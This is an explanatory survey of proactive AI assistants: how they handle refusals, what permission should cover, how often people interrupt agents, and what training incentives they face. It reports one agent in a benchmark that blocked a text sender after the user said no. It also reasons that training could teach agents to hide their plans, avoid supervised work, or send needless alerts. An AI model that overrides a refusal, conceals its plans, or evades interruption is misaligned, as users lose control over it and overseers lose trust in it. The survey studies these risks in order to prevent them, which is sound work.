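ProMemAssist is an assistant for smart glasses that estimates how much the wearer is holding in mind before it speaks. Its developers had 12 people each use both it and an alternative. The sessions lasted about an hour and covered four set tasks, which was enough to learn how people reacted to the messages and how burdensome they found them, but not whether they would still welcome the help after a month.

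SCALA, a classroom assistant, was deployed for a whole semester with 1,508 students. The study had no comparison group and, to protect privacy, didn't link students' identities to their questions, so nobody can tell whether the students who used SCALA learned more. Students also used it little, averaging fewer than two sessions each (2,608 in total).

The programming studies don't fill this gap. Chen and colleagues observed each student for 40 minutes. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students compared three versions of another proactive programming assistant in sessions of about 90 minutes. The two-month study measured only how developers responded to suggestions. Al Awad and colleagues note that developers might get used to better timing and become harder to please.

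Short studies could also miss harm that builds up slowly. A student who gets an unprompted hint for every bug may finish more exercises this week but be worse at finding bugs alone by the end of the year. Randomizing whether the assistant offers a hint for each bug wouldn't reveal this, because every student would get hints for some bugs and not for others. Researchers would have to assign some students to unprompted help and others to none for several months, then test them all with the assistant switched off.

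## What should an agent do when its own initiative is refused or stopped?

People usually know what they are stopping when they requested the work. If the agent started the work itself, they may not know how far the work has got or what else the agent has planned. An assistant that proposes rebooking a cancelled flight may already have held a seat and scheduled a fare check for midnight. If the user says no, the assistant has to work out whether to release the seat, cancel the fare check and offer to rebook the next time a flight is cancelled.

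### An agent that asked and then ignored the answer

In *KnowU-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents step in at the right times and what they do after a refusal. They gave eleven models 192 tasks on an emulated Android phone with 23 apps. In 42 tasks the instructions were explicit, and in 86 they left out something that depended on the user's preferences. The other 64 came with no request. In these, the agent had access to the time, the place, what was on the screen and what the user had done in recent weeks, and it could go ahead, ask first or stay silent.

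A language model played four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. It worked from a written profile of each user, which the agent never saw, and accepted or rejected the agent's proposals. Each unrequested task had a version for each user because the right response depended on their habits. For example, the grandmother checks the Beijing weather every morning, so an agent should open the forecast for her at 8:10, but not for someone without that habit.

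Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, passed 44 of the 64 unrequested tasks, or 69%. It passed 44% of the tasks that depended on preferences, the only ones that fit the claim in the paper's abstract that even leading models fall below 50% on vague instructions. Chen and colleagues sorted Claude's 20 failures on unrequested tasks into four kinds. The counts below match their percentages, and the examples come from various runs in the benchmark.

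| Kind of failure | Claude's failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in when nothing called for it | 12 | Opened a shopping app and started browsing without asking |
| Did nothing when the user's routine called for help | 4 | Left the grandmother's morning forecast unopened |
| Decided correctly but got stuck in an app | 3 | Failed to delete old screenshots because previews and pop-ups got in the way |
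| Acted after the user said no | 1 | Blocked the sender of a text message |

In the last example, the developer receives a text saying "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The developer does not usually save such numbers, so the agent should have left the message alone. It asked whether to act, and the developer said no. The agent then decided that the message was spam, labelled the sender as a spammer and blocked the number.

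In another of the benchmark's tasks, an agent passes by blocking a suspicious sender without being asked. Chen and colleagues think the agent here overgeneralized from cases like that. It may also have taken the refusal as a sign that Bob was unwelcome. It had presumably asked about saving the number, so a rule against doing what the user had just refused wouldn't have stopped it from blocking Bob. The developer would have little reason to check for a blocked number after telling the agent to leave things alone.

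A single failure can't show how common this is. Chen and colleagues also measured how often models gave up after a refusal. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best rate, 83%, which means it still carried on after about one refusal in six. These rates are probably based on few refusals. Claude's rate was no higher, yet it had only one failure of this kind, so if both figures count the same events, it was refused at most six times. Despite having the best rate, the Qwen model was poor at judging when to step in and when to stay silent, so accepting a refusal seems to be a separate ability.

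### What a refusal should change

Suppose the user has allowed the assistant to hold seats but not to buy tickets. The assistant holds a seat on another flight, asks whether to buy it, and gets the answer "No". The user might mean any of the following:

| What the user means | Held seat | Permission to hold seats | Midnight fare check | Next cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not that flight" | Give it up | Unchanged | Keep it | Hold a seat and ask |
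| "I'm taking the train" | Give it up | Unchanged | Cancel it | Hold a seat and ask |
| "Don't hold seats for me" | Give it up | Withdrawn | Keep it, but only to report fares | Report the cancellation |
| "Leave my travel alone" | Give it up | Withdrawn | Cancel it | Stay silent |

Whichever the user means, the assistant shouldn't buy the ticket and should give up the seat. If the hold is free and expires by itself, the assistant can let it run out, which gives the user time to reconsider. If the airline will charge for the seat unless someone cancels, the assistant should cancel the hold and tell the user.

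The answers differ about everything else, so the assistant needs to find out more, or do less until it knows. When it first asks about the ticket, it could offer "not this flight" and "stop holding seats" as replies. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, recommend developing such controls, including ways to refuse or correct an agent, graded levels of permission, and explanations of why the agent is stepping in now. They propose these as research directions and don't test them.

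A refusal can reduce what an agent is allowed to do, but it shouldn't expand it. By this rule, the developer's "no" didn't give the agent permission to block Bob, whatever it suggested about the developer's opinion of him.

Nor is it enough for the agent to treat a refusal as evidence of what the user wants. Suppose the assistant was 80% sure that the user needed another flight. A user who needs one would turn down the proposal 20% of the time, perhaps because they are busy, and a user who doesn't would turn it down 90% of the time. After a refusal, the probability that the user needs the flight is

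(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 47%.

If the flight is to a wedding, a wanted ticket might be worth 50 points and an unwanted one might lose 20. Buying the ticket would still be worth 0.47 × 50 − 0.53 × 20, or about 13 points on average. An assistant that only updated its estimate of whether the user wants the ticket would buy it right after the user said no, so the refusal has to rule out the purchase, however valuable it looks.

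The fare check can accidentally undo a refusal. When the assistant starts again at midnight, it finds a cancelled flight, no replacement and one seat left, the same facts that led it to hold a seat before. Unless it has a record of the user's refusal, it will probably hold another seat and ask again. The harness should therefore save the refusal where later runs will read it, along with what would justify raising the matter again, such as a cancellation of the user's train.

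Asking again without new information can wear the user down. The software developer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that confirmation fatigue is real and that making people click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe. If the user approves a repeated request just to be rid of it, their approval is poor evidence that they want what the agent proposed.

For later flights, one refusal should make the assistant somewhat less ready to hold a seat, but it doesn't show that the user never wants to hear about cancellations. If the assistant isn't sure how much to infer, it can report the next cancellation and ask before holding anything. An unnecessary question will probably reduce the user's trust less than another unwanted step.

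### Withdrawing permission from work in progress

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, proposes that the user create a record, called a mandate, of what an agent may do on their behalf. The user could revoke it at any time. For example, "take care of my travel" might become standing goals to monitor and book trips, a spending limit, and a rule against bookings the user hasn't confirmed. Developers would have to store the mandate separately from what the agent learns about the user, and enforce its limits outside the model.

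These rules handle the wedding correctly because, as in Tang and colleagues' decision rule, the agent never considers a booking it isn't allowed to make. The same rules would have protected Bob if the developer's mandate had required the agent to get confirmation before blocking people.

They don't prevent the assistant from pestering the user, though. In the theory, an agent considers stepping in when its readiness passes a threshold, and the threshold falls as the situation becomes more urgent. So as the hold on the seat runs out, the assistant may raise the rebooking again even though the user has already answered. It still can't buy the ticket, but it has to learn from the first refusal that it should keep quiet.

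The assistant can't use what it learns to change its mandate without the user's explicit approval, so after ten refusals it still has permission to hold an eleventh seat. A designer could have the assistant point this out and ask whether the user wants to withdraw the permission.

If the assistant has given the hotel booking to a child agent, the child may do only what the assistant was entitled to pass on. So when the user withdraws permission for the trip, the child should lose it too. Software would have to guarantee this while the chain of agents is changing, as it does during a withdrawal, and the paper lists how to do so as an open problem.

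None of the paper's thirteen requirements for developers covers what happens to work already under way, such as the held seat, when the user withdraws permission. As with revoked airline credentials, an assistant that loses all its permissions at once can't clean up after itself. Permission to hold a seat could therefore include a narrow permission that lasts until the hold ends and lets the assistant release the seat but not exchange it for another.

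The paper also distinguishes shutting an agent down from withdrawing its permissions. If the user only shuts the assistant down, it will have the same permissions when it restarts. If they only withdraw its permission to book travel, it can keep running and watch their mail for other purposes. A user who says "leave my travel alone" probably wants only to withdraw that permission, while someone who suspects that an attacker controls the assistant needs to do both.

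### How often users and agents stop each other

Figures from everyday use are available for requested work, mostly programming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it work without approving each step. People who had used it 750 times did this in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every action in advance to stepping in when something seems wrong.

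Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that some of its questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. The table shows the most common reasons Claude Code stopped to ask and the most common reasons users interrupted it.

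| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
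| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These figures come from one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the reasons. They show how often each side stopped the work, but not whether Claude respected a refusal. People may interrupt self-started work less often because they aren't watching it.

### What stops and alerts teach an agent

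A developer who trains an agent on records of such sessions has to decide how to score the runs that users stopped. Suppose a completed task earns 10 points and a stopped one earns nothing. If the agent reports its plan before acting, users stop it in 30% of runs, so it earns 7 points on average. If it acts without reporting, users notice soon enough to stop it in only 5% of runs, so it averages 9.5. Training would then favour agents that don't report their plans, although the developer never meant to reward this.

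By the same reasoning, an agent could learn to prefer work where people seldom step in. Oversight does vary between tasks. Among tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks.

Researchers have observed this kind of learning in small simulated worlds, where Sarsa learned to avoid interruptions and Q-learning didn't. For language-model agents, the argument is an inference from how training works. Its strength depends on whether the developer scores a stopped run lower than a completed one.

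Penalizing an agent for every interruption would often punish good work. In Anthropic's data, 14% of interruptions happened because users had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, which is no criticism of the agent. In another 32%, users supplied context or a correction that the agent may have had no way to know.

Rewarding alerts creates the opposite incentive. Suppose an assistant earns a point whenever the user accepts an alert and loses nothing when they ignore one. If it sends two alerts the user is sure to accept, it earns 2 points. If it adds 18 doubtful ones and the user accepts one of them, it earns 3, so training favours sending all 20. Deducting 0.2 points per alert reverses this, because sending two alerts then earns 1.6 points and sending 20 loses 1. Kaur and colleagues warn more generally against judging these agents by engagement alone, since people may spend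 more time with a system without benefiting from it.

Current agents tend to step in too readily. In KnowU-Bench, Claude stepped in when it shouldn't have three times as often as it failed to help, and most models in HALO spoke up too early more often than too late. But neither test shows what caused this tendency, so attributing it to rewards for alerts would be a guess.

A developer could try to encourage openness by giving the agent partial credit when a user refuses a plan it reported. In the first example, a refused plan would have to earn more than 8.3 points for reporting to score better than acting unannounced. But with that much credit, the assistant could score almost as well by proposing things nobody wants. The developer could instead penalize unreported actions by more than 2.5 points. If the developer detects only half of them, the penalty must exceed 5 points, and it must rise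 further as the agent gets better at avoiding notice.
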